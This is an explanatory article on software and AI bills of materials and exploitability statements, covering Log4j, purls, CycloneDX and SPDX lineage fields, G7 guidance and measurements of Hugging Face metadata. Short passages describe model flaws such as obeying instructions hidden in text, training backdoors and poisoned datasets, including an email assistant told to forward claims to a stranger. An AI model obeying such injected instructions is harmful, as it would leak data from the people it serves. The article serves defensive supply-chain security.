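# AI bills of materials and exploitability statements for tracing model flaws to deployments

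## What are bills of materials and exploitability statements?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components and how they depend on each other. An exploitability statement, or Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, is a machine-readable claim about whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. Both come from software security, and governments and standards bodies have begun to extend them to AI.

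Bills of materials and exploitability statements are for people who run software that somebody else wrote. A company with an AI product is nearly always in that position. It takes a model from one developer and the code that runs the model from another, then adds a layer of its own. Such a company is a deployer, meaning that it puts an AI system to use and has to deal with the system's faults. When somebody discloses a flaw in a component, an SBOM helps the deployer find out whether it has that component. If it does, a VEX statement helps it find out whether the flaw matters in the way it uses the component.

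Both questions proved very hard to answer in December 2021, when a flaw in Log4j became public. Log4j is a free library (a ready-made piece of code) that Java programs use to log their activity. An attacker who could get the right text into a log message could make the program download and run code from a server the attacker chose. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and nobody had a full list of where it had ended up. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major incidents, reports that one federal department's response took 33,000 hours. Some organisations already had SBOMs, and the board spoke to groups that represent them. *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make 'SBOM' functional* (Friedman, 2022) reports that none of these groups could point to a case of using an SBOM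 to find vulnerable copies.

### From an advisory to a running system

Matching a flaw to a product requires names for both the flaw and the component. The flaw's name is its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that dates from 1999. The Log4j flaw, for example, is CVE-2021-44228.

For the component, most newer tools use the package URL, or purl. Under Ecma International's *Package-URL (PURL) specification* (2025), a purl has up to seven parts. The purl for one release of Log4j's main package uses five of them:

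`pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`

From left to right, these are a fixed prefix, the system that distributes the package (Maven, for Java), the group that publishes it, the package's name and the version. The standard makes the version optional, which matters because the purpose is to compare versions. A tool can generate a purl automatically. In the older scheme, Common Platform Enumeration, the vendor and product names must match an official dictionary whose entries people pick by hand, as Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*. All SBOM and VEX formats and the format for CVE records now accept purls, according to AboutCode (2026), an open-source organisation whose members help to edit the standard. The same string can therefore appear both in a list of parts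 and in a warning about one of them.

The SBOM is the list of parts. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including some from thirteen other countries, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which sets out what every SBOM should contain. Each entry should give the component's name, version, producer and licence, at least one identifier such as a purl, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). The SBOM should also record which components need which others to work. These relationships form a dependency graph.

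Suppose a firm sells an invoicing program, version 4.2. The program uses a reporting library, which uses log4j-core 2.14.1. The firm's programmers chose only the reporting library and may not know that they also ship Log4j. Log4j is a transitive dependency of the invoicing program, and the dependency graph shows it.

For a deployer that runs the invoicing program, the lookup then goes like this:

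1. In its advisory, the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, names log4j-core as the faulty component and gives the affected versions: from 2.0-beta9 up to but not including 2.3.1, from 2.4 up to 2.12.3, and from 2.13.0 up to 2.17.0.
2. The deployer searches its SBOMs for log4j-core and compares version numbers. Version 2.14.1 lies between 2.13.0 and 2.17.0, so it is affected.
3. The deployer follows the dependency graph upwards from log4j-core, through the reporting library, to invoicing program 4.2.
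4. In its asset inventory, a separate record of which machines run which products, the deployer finds the servers that run invoicing program 4.2.

Suppliers cannot provide the asset inventory, because only the deployer knows where it has installed things. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended an accurate inventory and better SBOM tools.

The lookup is reliable only if it uses the exact package name and the current range of affected versions. Apache's advisory lists programs that use only log4j-api, a sister package, as unaffected, so a search for any name containing "Log4j" would raise false alarms. The affected range can also change. In a December 2021 alert, CISA (2021) gave it as 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1. Apache's fix in version 2.15.0 then proved incomplete in some configurations, and Apache's range now runs to just below 2.17.0. A deployer who did the lookup only once, in the first week,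 and moved to 2.15.0 would have wrongly believed it was safe.

Scanning tools can compare versions automatically, but not always reliably. Rosso and colleagues tested seven scanners on sixteen handmade SBOMs whose correct results they had worked out in advance. Two scanners, Grype and dep-scan, ignored the version number inside the purl and looked for it in a separate, optional field. When that field was missing, they reported no vulnerability and gave no warning. Most of the seven also failed to look up components that had only the older kind of identifier, and some still displayed those components as if they had been scanned. The purl standard allows such differences because it specifies how to write a purl but not how to compare two of them. Some developers updated their tools after the researchers told them the results, so the individual failures may have been fixed, but the lack of an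 agreed matching rule is a longer-lasting problem.

### What an absent entry proves

Deployers often search an SBOM for the component affected by a new vulnerability and do not find it. CISA wants them to be able to conclude that the vulnerability "does not affect them". Under the heading "Coverage", its 2026 minimum elements therefore call for an SBOM to list all the software's components, including transitive dependencies.

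This holds only if the list is complete. The 2021 version of the minimum elements, from another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), required only top-level dependencies. An SBOM for the invoicing program could have met that standard by listing the reporting library without the library's own dependencies. Anyone who searched it for Log4j would have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the program didn't use it.

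Lists also miss components for more ordinary reasons. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran two popular SBOM generators on gym, OpenAI's Python library for reinforcement learning. Gym's requirements file names 15 packages, but both generators found only five because they skipped any package listed with a range of acceptable versions instead of an exact one. The researchers then used a package manager to work out the exact versions and write them to a lock file, which records everything the program installs. Both generators found 32 components in the lock file. The SBOMs made from the requirements file had missed 27 of these, and nothing in their format showed that the lists were incomplete.

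SBOM generators can miss code that a programmer pasted in from another project, because there is no package for them to find. CISA suggests entering such code by hand, as if it were a named copy of the original project. When an SBOM's author knows that information is missing, CISA wants the author to mark the gap and say whether the information is unknown or withheld. The recipient then knows where a component missing from the SBOM may still be in the software.

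Rosso and colleagues are stricter than CISA and hold that a scan that finds nothing supports no conclusion about a product's security. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because CISA's inference concerns one named component and a list that the recipient has reason to trust, while Rosso and colleagues consider the whole scanning process. The vulnerability database may be out of date, the identifiers may not match, and the scanner may have skipped the entry. A deployer who argues "not listed, so not affected" needs reason to trust every part of this process, and a complete SBOM supplies only some of those reasons.

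### VEX statements

When the lookup finds a match, the deployer knows that the faulty component is present but not yet whether anyone can exploit the flaw. VEX is meant to provide that information. NTIA's *Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2021), an early overview, explains that in many cases a flaw in a component is not exploitable in the finished product, so customers waste time investigating it.

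There is little data on how often scanners report flaws that don't affect the software. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 scanner findings by hand across 16 open-source projects and could confirm only nine, making 92% of them false alarms. In one Ruby project, the scanners had reported ten flaws in a large web-programming library. Nearly all of them concerned attacks over HTTP, and the project never loaded the parts of the library in question. Sixteen small projects are too few to generalize the 92% figure far beyond them. But the same researchers also ran an automatic check on 12 popular Go projects and found that only 31 of 121 reported flaws were in code the program could reach.

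CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines a VEX statement as a single status for a single vulnerability in one or more products. Several file formats can carry these statements. The product's supplier often writes them, but third parties may too.

An exploitability statement assigns one of four statuses. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a collection of use cases, illustrates them with the Log4j flaw and an imaginary supplier. Version 4.2 of the supplier's product ABC is "not affected", because the supplier removed the vulnerable code before shipping. Version 1.0 of product DEF is "affected", and customers should move to version 1.1, which is "fixed". Version 17.4 of product GHI is "under investigation", which commits the supplier to a further statement. An "affected" status must come with an action for the customer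 to take, and a "not affected" status with a reason. If a supplier has published nothing about a product, the customer cannot infer any status.

A "not affected" status saves everybody work, but a careless supplier could assign it wrongly and harm the customer, so the reason behind it matters. CISA has five standard reason codes, called justifications. The examples below come from a companion paper with the same main title, CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), which deals only with justifications.

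| Justification | What the author claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not contain the faulty component. | A program in Python and Elixir has no Java code, so the Log4j flaw cannot affect it. |
| Vulnerable code not present | The product contains the component without its faulty part. | The compiler stripped out the faulty function. |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The faulty code is in the product, but the product never runs it. | A program uses the OpenSSL library only for random numbers and never calls the code with the Heartbleed flaw. |
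| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The product uses the faulty code, but an attacker has no way to influence it. | A logging function runs only during installation or after a hardware failure. |
| Inline mitigations already exist | An attacker can influence the faulty code, but a built-in protection stops the attack. | A device's own firewall, which the user cannot change, blocks the network port that the attack needs. |

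"Inline mitigations already exist" applies only if the protection completely prevents exploitation by known methods of attack, so a filter that stops most attempts does not qualify. The protection must also be one that neither the attacker nor the user can switch off.

A VEX statement is a claim by its author, and CISA leaves customers free to reject it. Zhou and colleagues complain that VEX is only a format for communicating an analysis, which somebody still has to do. VEX moves that burden from the customer to the supplier, who must trace whether the program ever reaches the faulty code. The justifications paper does not cover attacks that chain several flaws together when some of those flaws are still unknown. A statement about "all versions" of a product also covers future versions. For example, a supplier might state that all versions of its program are unaffected by Log4j because the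 program is written in Rust and uses no Java. If the supplier later rewrites the program in Java and forgets the old statement, the statement becomes false.

Customers' tools also need better support for VEX statements. In one test, Rosso and colleagues gave seven scanners an SBOM with a VEX statement that should have made them drop a vulnerability from their reports. Only Dependency-Track did so, and only after the user triggered the step by hand. Grype warned that it could not use the statement, which was in a format it did not support. The other five kept reporting the vulnerability.

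### Models, frameworks and two kinds of flaw

An AI product contains the same sort of code as the invoicing program, plus a model. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A base model is one that others build on, and a derived model is the result. A developer can train the base model further on a narrower task (a fine-tune) or produce a small add-on file that adjusts its behaviour (an adapter). A quantized copy stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. A merge blends the weights of several models, and a distilled model is a new, usually smaller one trained to imitate the original's answers. People also build on derived models, and the chain of models behind a given one is its lineage.

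The framework is the code around the weights that loads the model, serves its answers to users or connects it to documents and other software. Many deployers use a hosted model, which means they send requests to a provider over the internet and get answers back without holding the weights.

CISA treats AI as software, so the 2026 minimum elements apply to it. But the agency acknowledges that AI systems may have components those elements do not capture, and it leaves the extra fields to separate guidance from the G7 countries. It also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. An ordinary SBOM may well list every Python package in a chatbot but omit the weights, in which case readers cannot conclude from a model's absence in the SBOM that the chatbot does not use it. Hosted models also share a problem that CISA describes for online services in general. Providers change the software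 so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient.

An AI product can have flaws in its framework or in its model. A framework flaw is a vulnerability in code. For example, a library that opens model files might, by mistake, run any program hidden inside one. This is the same kind of fault as the one in Log4j. It is in a particular package that has a purl, it can get a CVE identifier, and the maintainers can publish a release without it. A model flaw is a weakness in what the trained weights do. For example, a model summarising a document may obey an instruction hidden in it. Or somebody may have tampered with the training so that a secret phrase triggers harmful behaviour, which is known as a backdoor.

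One incident can involve both kinds. Suppose a model follows a hidden instruction and writes a destructive command, and the framework passes that command to the operating system unchecked. The framework's maintainers can add a check, but the model is still prone to follow such instructions, and the next product that uses it will have the same problem without the check.

A framework flaw normally has a version-pinned fix, which a model flaw often lacks. Such a fix is a repair tied to a stated release, so that later versions are free of the flaw and earlier ones are not. The Log4j lookup depends on this kind of fix at almost every step. Apache's range ends at 2.17.0 because that release contains the repair, and a deployer compares its own version with that number to find out whether it is affected. "Fixed" means that a product has the repair, and the usual advice under "affected" is to upgrade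 to it. Apache was also able to resolve the problem with 2.15.0 by finding the remaining fault in the code, correcting it and releasing a new version.

A tendency to obey hidden instructions has no such location. Further training may make the next release obey them less often, but a lower rate doesn't establish that the release is safe, so the writer of an advisory has no obvious place to end the range of affected versions. If a company fine-tuned the old base model, its model is a separate file with its own name and does not receive improvements to the base model the way software receives a library update. The company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new base and test the result again. The provider of a hosted model can change the weights without changing the name, and then the deployer may have no version number to check.

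## What does an AI bill of materials record?

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is an SBOM that also lists the models, datasets and related parts of an AI system. Two established SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), have fields for these parts. CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit, and its developers call their form of AI-BOM an ML-BOM. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a list of the information an AI-BOM should contain, whatever its format.

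In a hypothetical example, a research lab publishes a base model, B. A software firm fine-tunes B on office documents and publishes the result as F. A volunteer then makes a quantized copy of F, called Q. An insurance company downloads Q and builds two products on it. One summarises internal documents for staff and has no tools, so it can only produce text. The other is an email assistant that reads mail from outside the company and can send messages. If somebody discloses a flaw in B, the insurer needs to find both products, although it has never downloaded B and its staff may not know that B exists.

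### How CycloneDX identifies a model

CycloneDX has covered AI models since version 1.5, which OWASP CycloneDX dates to June 2023. The latest release is version 1.7, from October 2025. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v1.7 released*, authors can now cite the source of each piece of information and who is responsible for it, which helps when several people and tools contribute to one record. Ecma International made version 1.7 a formal standard in its *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). The developers plan to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expect Ecma to approve it in December, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*.

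A specification defines the fields but leaves authors a lot of freedom in how they fill them. The *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which OWASP CycloneDX's developers published in March 2026, advises on filling them in for models and works through real examples from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Every component in a CycloneDX file has a type, such as "application" or "file", and the type for a model is "machine-learning-model". If the file describes one model, the model's entry goes at the top, under "metadata", and the file is an ML-BOM. If the file describes a larger product, the model can appear in the list of components with the ordinary software.

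The model's main identifier is a purl. This is the one for Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba Cloud:

`pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9c57b252f3149c1408daf4d649ec8b6c85`

The long string after the @ sign is a commit hash. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a recorded history, and every saved state of the folder has its own hash. OWASP CycloneDX uses these hashes as version numbers because many models have no software-style release numbers.

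A commit hash identifies a model version precisely, because any change to a file in the repository produces a new hash. But unlike Log4j release numbers, commit hashes don't show which of two versions is older. An advisory about a model therefore has to list every affected commit, or the deployer has to check the repository's history. The version in a purl can also be a tag or a branch. A branch is riskier because a name such as "main" refers to whatever commit is newest, so the same purl could refer to one set of weights in March and another in June.

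The repository usually holds more than weights. Qwen-7B's has configuration files, Python code and eight files of weights. OWASP CycloneDX shows how to give each file its own entry by adding the file's path to the purl after a # sign. In this example, the configuration file, the Python code and the weights all have different commit hashes, and none matches the repository's hash. Separate entries are useful because a new commit may change only the documentation. A reader comparing repository versions would then think the model had changed, but the entries for the weights would show that it had not. Listing the Python code separately also helps, since code that comes with the model can still have a framework flaw.

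An author who has listed all the files can mark the list as "complete", which tells readers how to take a missing entry.

A component can also include a hash of the file. If the insurer copies Q to its own storage under a new name and somebody there writes a new purl for it, the purl no longer matches the one on Hugging Face, but the file hash still does. File hashes can't show that two models are related, though, because quantizing F changes the file, giving Q a completely different hash.

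For models that never leave the company that made them, OWASP CycloneDX suggests using a property under a name the company has registered. Its example is an internal model number at an invented firm, ACME. The number works well inside ACME, but outsiders who write advisories will not know it, so ACME can only connect the model to a public advisory through another field, such as its lineage.

Quantized copies need particular care because one repository often holds several. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-GGUF repository has four versions at different levels of compression. Each is a single file in GGUF, a format that packs the weights together with the settings needed to run them. OWASP CycloneDX treats each file as a model and gives it its own entry, with a purl that ends in the file name, for example `#Qwen3-8B-Q4_K_M.gguf`. With only the repository's purl, the insurer would know that it ran some compressed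 copy of Qwen3-8B but not which one.

### The model card, the data and the settings

Developers often publish a model with a model card, a document about its intended uses, training and limits. CycloneDX has a machine-readable version, the `modelCard` object, which only components of the model type may include. One part covers the task, architecture and training data, another holds test results, and a third covers intended users, known limitations and ethical risks.

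The training data record is the most useful part of an AI bill of materials for tracing flaws. If a public dataset is found to have been poisoned by an attacker, every deployer will want to know which models were trained on it. An author can describe a dataset briefly in the model card or list it as a separate component. OWASP CycloneDX recommends separate entries for most security work. In one example, the bill of materials for a medical model identifies the public dataset UltraFeedback by a purl with a commit hash, so a search for the dataset would find the model. A brief description suits data that is hard to list as a component, such as private patient records. Outsiders can then learn that a private dataset exists and perhaps what it is about, but not what it contains.

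An AI bill of materials records settings as named properties. OWASP CycloneDX reserves groups of names for models, tokenizers (the programs that split text into the units a model processes) and prompts. The properties for Qwen-7B include its context length (the longest text it can handle) and the number format of its weights. Authors can also describe the prompt template, which arranges a user's text before it reaches the model.

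The card's list of use cases contains the uses that the author envisions for the model, rather than its actual deployments. The example for Qwen-7B lists code completion, translation and customer-service chatbots, but a deployer may use the model for any of these or for something else.

A well-formed card can still be wrong. OWASP CycloneDX gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The score should fall within its interval, but the format stores all three numbers as text and has no rule that would catch the mistake. The card's design follows a Google toolkit that Google has since archived, and the developers plan significant changes in future versions.

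### Lineage

The `pedigree` field, which records where a component came from, matters most to the insurer. OWASP CycloneDX introduced it in March 2019, before the AI fields, for forked software, where a programmer copies a project and then changes the code. The field can list each change made to the original. A fine-tune has no such list, since training may change every weight slightly.

The list of ancestors carries over to models. OWASP CycloneDX says authors should use it whenever a model derives from another, and gives five common cases, which are fine-tuning, quantization, conversion to another file format, adapters, and pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. These examples don't include merging or distillation, but the field can record both, since it can list several ancestors for a merged model.

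Each ancestor is a full component entry, so it can have its own purl and pedigree. An author can write out the whole chain in one file, or name only the immediate parent and leave readers to find that parent's ML-BOM through its purl or a link.

The related `descendants` field lists any models the author knows were made from this one. The lab that publishes B could use it to list early fine-tunes, but not models that don't exist yet. Another field, `variants`, lists components that are clearly related when it is unclear whether either derives from the other.

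The guide's main example of a pedigree is for a version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that the company Unsloth adapted for its own training software. The purl for Meta's model ends at the name, without a commit, so a reader knows which model Unsloth started from but not which version. The list of ancestors also has no code for the kind of change. Only a free-text description explains what Unsloth did, so a program that sorts derived models into fine-tunes and quantized copies would have to interpret that text. The distinction matters if a flaw survives one kind of change more often than another.

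### Searching for a base model

The insurer could record its two products in CycloneDX like this. Real commit and file hashes are longer, and a full record would also list the ordinary software.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "summariser",
      "name": "Document summariser",
      "version": "3.1"
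    },
    {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "email-assistant",
      "name": "Email assistant",
      "version": "1.4"
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "Q",
      "name": "F-Q4_K_M.gguf",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/volunteer/F-GGUF@c3d4e5f#F-Q4_K_M.gguf",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c07..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
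          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "F",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/softwarefirm/F@b2c3d4e",
            "pedigree": {
              "ancestors": [
                {
                  "type": "machine-learning-model",
                  "name": "B",
                  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/lab/B@a1b2c3d"
                }
              ]
            }
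          }
        ]
      }
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "summariser", "dependsOn": ["Q"] },
    { "ref": "email-assistant", "dependsOn": ["Q"] }
  ]
}
```

The `bom-ref` values are short labels that let one part of the file point to another. When an advisory about B appears, the search takes three steps:

1. The insurer searches the whole file for B's purl and finds it in the innermost entry.
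2. Reading outwards, it sees that B is an ancestor of F and that F is an ancestor of Q.
3. Under `dependencies`, it looks for everything that depends on Q and finds the summariser and the email assistant.

The insurer's asset inventory then gives the servers, as in the Log4j case.

The search tool has to search the pedigree fields, because the insurer doesn't run B and so B is not in the main list of components. The chain must also be unbroken. If the volunteer had named F as the parent of Q, but the software firm had never said what F came from, the insurer could trace Q only as far as F. Publishers often leave such fields empty.

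A successful search proves less here than it does for Log4j. A program that includes log4j-core 2.14.1 contains the faulty code itself, but Q contains none of B's files, only weights that two other parties computed from B's weights. The insurer now knows that Q descends from B, but not whether Q inherited the flaw.

### Models and relationships in SPDX

SPDX records much the same facts but grew out of different concerns. In 2021 its community formed a working group to find out whether SBOMs could hold what AI developers need for regulation, licences, audits and transparency. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) is an insider account of the work. By May 2024 the group had held 82 open meetings with 92 participants, of whom 20 came to more than six. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, although the paper's breakdown of 20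 for models and 18 for datasets adds up to 38.

The group deliberately kept the list short. A field had to be relevant, there had to be a way to represent it, and the members had to agree that it was necessary. They made only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields compulsory, choosing information that projects were likely to have already. This makes the format easier to adopt, but a valid record can contain fairly little information. Rajbahadur and colleagues don't present the result as the definitive AI-BOM, and they call CycloneDX a credible alternative.

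SPDX 3.0 added the fields in April 2024 as two profiles, each a set of fields for a particular purpose. The AI profile covers a model's identity, architecture, training, limitations and risks. The Dataset profile covers where data came from, how it was collected and processed, and whether it contains biases or sensitive information. SPDX's *AI* also requires each AI package to have exactly one concluded licence, which is the licence the record's author has decided applies.

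The latest stable release of SPDX is 3.0.1, published in December 2024 (SPDX, 2024). In January 2026, SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate for version 3.1, for testing only, and warned that features might still change. SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final version by September. The current SPDX standard from ISO, the international standards body, dates from 2021, but a draft revision includes both AI profiles.

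Where CycloneDX nests a model's ancestors inside its entry, SPDX makes each link a separate statement with a start, a type and an end. The insurer's case needs five of them:

```text
Q                descendantOf   F
F                descendantOf   B
F                trainedOn      office documents
summariser       dependsOn      Q
email assistant  dependsOn      Q
```

A search for B follows the first two lines up to Q and the last two to the products. The third line allows a search that starts from the data. If the office documents turn out to contain poisoned text, the insurer can go from the dataset to F, then to Q, and then to both products. Separate statements also help when a publisher has left out the lineage, because a third party who works out that F comes from B can publish the missing link without editing the firm's record.

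However, authors can record the same connection in different ways. SPDX also defines `ancestorOf` and `hasVariant`, so one author may write that Q is a descendant of F, another that F is an ancestor of Q, and another that F has Q as a variant. A search tool must recognise all three. It must also check for `hasDataFile`, which an author might well use to connect a product to its model, since the type's definition mentions AI model files. Under SPDX, this type does not imply dependency, so a tool that followed only `dependsOn` would miss the product.

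No relationship type in SPDX 3.0.1 is specific to fine-tuning or quantizing. An author can explain the method in a text field such as *informationAboutTraining*, whose examples include fine-tuning, but a program would again have to interpret prose. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the release candidate increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and updates both AI profiles.

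SPDX can also record whether a vulnerability affects a component. Four relationship types, `affects`, `doesNotAffect`, `fixedIn` and `underInvestigationFor`, match the four VEX statuses. A fifth, `hasAssociatedVulnerability`, links a component to a vulnerability without giving a status. CycloneDX has supported VEX statements since version 1.4 in 2022, so either format can hold both the parts list and the exploitability statement.

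### The G7 minimum elements

CycloneDX and SPDX make most of the fields needed for tracing optional, but governments have started to state which ones they expect. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the minimum elements that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group agreed on. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, published it with CISA and their counterparts in the other G7 countries. The list adds detail to the outline in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper that the German agency published with its partners.

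The minimum elements are voluntary and create no legal requirement or technical standard. They add to the elements that every SBOM should have. The fifty AI-specific elements fall into seven clusters. The first, metadata, describes the AI-BOM itself, including who wrote it, when and with what tool. The others cover the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators.

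The model cluster has thirteen elements, more than any other. They include the name, version and producer, a hash of the weights or related files, and at least one identifier such as a purl. The author should list every identifier the model has, which improves the odds that one will match an advisory. An author without access to the model file should record the hash as unknown. This will usually be the case for hosted models, and their deployers cannot use a hash to check whether the provider has changed the weights.

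Lineage is part of the "Model description" element, along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. It covers known derivatives and the predecessor models used for fine-tuning or distillation. An author could satisfy this element by mentioning B in a paragraph of prose, but software that follows links from Q to F to B could not rely on that. The metadata cluster includes the relationship between software components when one is largely derived from another, and an author could use this for models too. It would have been better to require this explicitly for models, since both formats already have suitable fields.

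The security cluster has an element called "Vulnerability referencing", which is meant to help users decide whether to deploy a model when there is a known risk. It holds only a link to a database or repository that gives the exploitability of known vulnerabilities, and one fixed web address for the provider's security page is enough. The insurer would have to follow the link, find the right entry and work out whether it applies to Q. If the provider has published nothing there, the AI-BOM can meet the G7 guideline and still give no help. The working group accepts that an AI-BOM is not sufficient and wants organisations to connect it to scanners and security advisories.

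The table compares what the formats and the G7 list offer for tracing a flaw.

| Information | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 | G7 minimum elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Purl, file hashes, manufacturer and supplier | Identifiers such as purls, supplier | All known identifiers, producer, hash |
| Version | Often a commit hash | Package version | Version and date of last update |
| Lineage | Ancestors, descendants and variants under `pedigree` | `ancestorOf`, `descendantOf`, `hasVariant` | Part of "Model description" |
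| Data | Separate dataset entries or short descriptions | Dataset profile, `trainedOn`, `testedOn` | Ten elements, including origin and hash |
| Configuration | Settings for the model, tokenizer and prompt template | Mainly training settings | Model settings, data flows, security controls |
| Link to advisories | VEX statements | Vulnerability links and VEX statements | Link to a place that states exploitability |

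### Two deployments that look the same

In the insurer's record, the summariser and the email assistant differ only in their labels, names and version numbers. Both depend on Q, and a search for B returns both with no information that would justify treating them differently.

Yet the email assistant and the summariser have very different exposure to a model flaw. Suppose that B and Q both tend to obey instructions hidden in the text they read. Anyone can email the assistant such an instruction, perhaps one telling it to forward the last ten claims to a stranger. To reach the summariser, an attacker first has to get text into an internal document. Even then, the summariser can't send anything, so the likely harm is a misleading summary.

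The record omits the facts that explain this difference. It doesn't show where each product gets its text, which tools the model can use, or whether a person approves messages before they are sent. It also leaves out the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) and any filter on incoming mail. A scanner could not infer these facts from the name "Email assistant", although a person might guess some of them.

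The insurer could add some of this today. CycloneDX lets authors define their own properties, so the record could state that the assistant can send mail, but other companies' tools could not interpret the property. SPDX's *hyperparameter* field records settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, and does not describe a finished product. SPDX also has a field called `autonomyType` for whether a system can act without human involvement, but a "yes" would not show whether the action is writing a summary or sending an email.

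The G7 list comes closer. Its "System data flow" element covers connections to outside services, so it could show that one product receives mail from strangers. "Security controls" can include filters and defences against hidden instructions. The working group also considered a separate element for how much a system decides by itself, which could help in judging the damage from a compromise. The group left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules.

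Both formats are moving in this direction. Bennet describes a new SPDX profile for services that includes how an operator has configured a deployment. In CycloneDX 2.0, authors will be able to declare what an AI agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval. OWASP CycloneDX also plans a separate record of what the agent has done. With these fields, the insurer could distinguish its two products in machine-readable form. It would have to supply the information itself, because the lab, the software firm and the volunteer don't know what it has built on Q.

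## How complete are AI bills of materials, and who must supply them?

The insurer could trace B to its two products only because the software firm and the volunteer had each named the model they started from, which neither was required to do. Hugging Face lets publishers leave that field empty, along with most of the others that help trace a flaw, and a great many publishers do.

### What publishers fill in

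In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much information publishers provide. They took a snapshot of 2.94 million public models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran each one through a generator made by OWASP's GenAI Security Project. The generator collects what it can find on a model's page and in its settings files, writes a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100. The researchers did not fill gaps by hand.

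The average score was 54.31, and no model got more than 68.7. The score has five parts:

| Part of the score | Maximum points | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57, and the generator then takes a few percent off files that lack several important fields.

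The perfect result for required fields means very little, because these fields describe the file and not the model. They are the name and version of the file format, and the file's own serial number and version number, so they are present however little the publisher has said. The basic facts are more useful. Every file had a name, version and purl for the model, which is enough to find a model that a deployer downloads directly.

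The model card has the largest gaps. Only 38,542 models (39%) had any dataset listed, so a search of these records for a poisoned dataset could not rule out that the other 61% used it. About 17% listed technical limitations, and 10% included any information on safety risks. Licences were listed more often, for 71,640 models (73%).

Several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 files. This looks more like a fault in the generator than an omission by everyone who wrote a model card, since Hugging Face's model card template has a section on uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may have affected which fields appear. The low figure for model cards is therefore probably due in part to the generator.

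The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, so a publisher who named the wrong dataset would get the same score as one who named the right one. Nearly every file had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions went beyond placeholder text. Licence labels also often appear without the full licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that text in only 4.2% of 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences.

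### Models that do not name their parent

The base model is the most important field for tracing flaws, but Erfan and colleagues do not count it. A model can therefore do well in their study without any record of the model it was built from.

In August 2025, 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (29.6%) had a base-model tag, according to Jewitt and colleagues. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues had also put the share below 30% in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

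Neither figure measures the share of derived models that name their parent, which would be more useful to know. The untagged 70% include models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, and huge numbers of models that nobody uses. Jewitt and colleagues found a dataset tag on only 7.1% of all models, compared with 39% of the more popular models in the later study. Lineage is probably also better documented for models in real use, though I don't expect the gap to close.

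When the tag identifying a model's parent is missing, the text of the model card sometimes names the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test on 2,055 derived models from a benchmark that leaves out the tags. A simple program listed the model names in each card in order of appearance, and the first name was the right base model 54.2% of the time. A machine-learning method that predicts parents from the known links between other models was right 44.2% of the time. Model cards are therefore worth checking, although the benchmark can include only models whose parents are known, and their cards are probably better than average.

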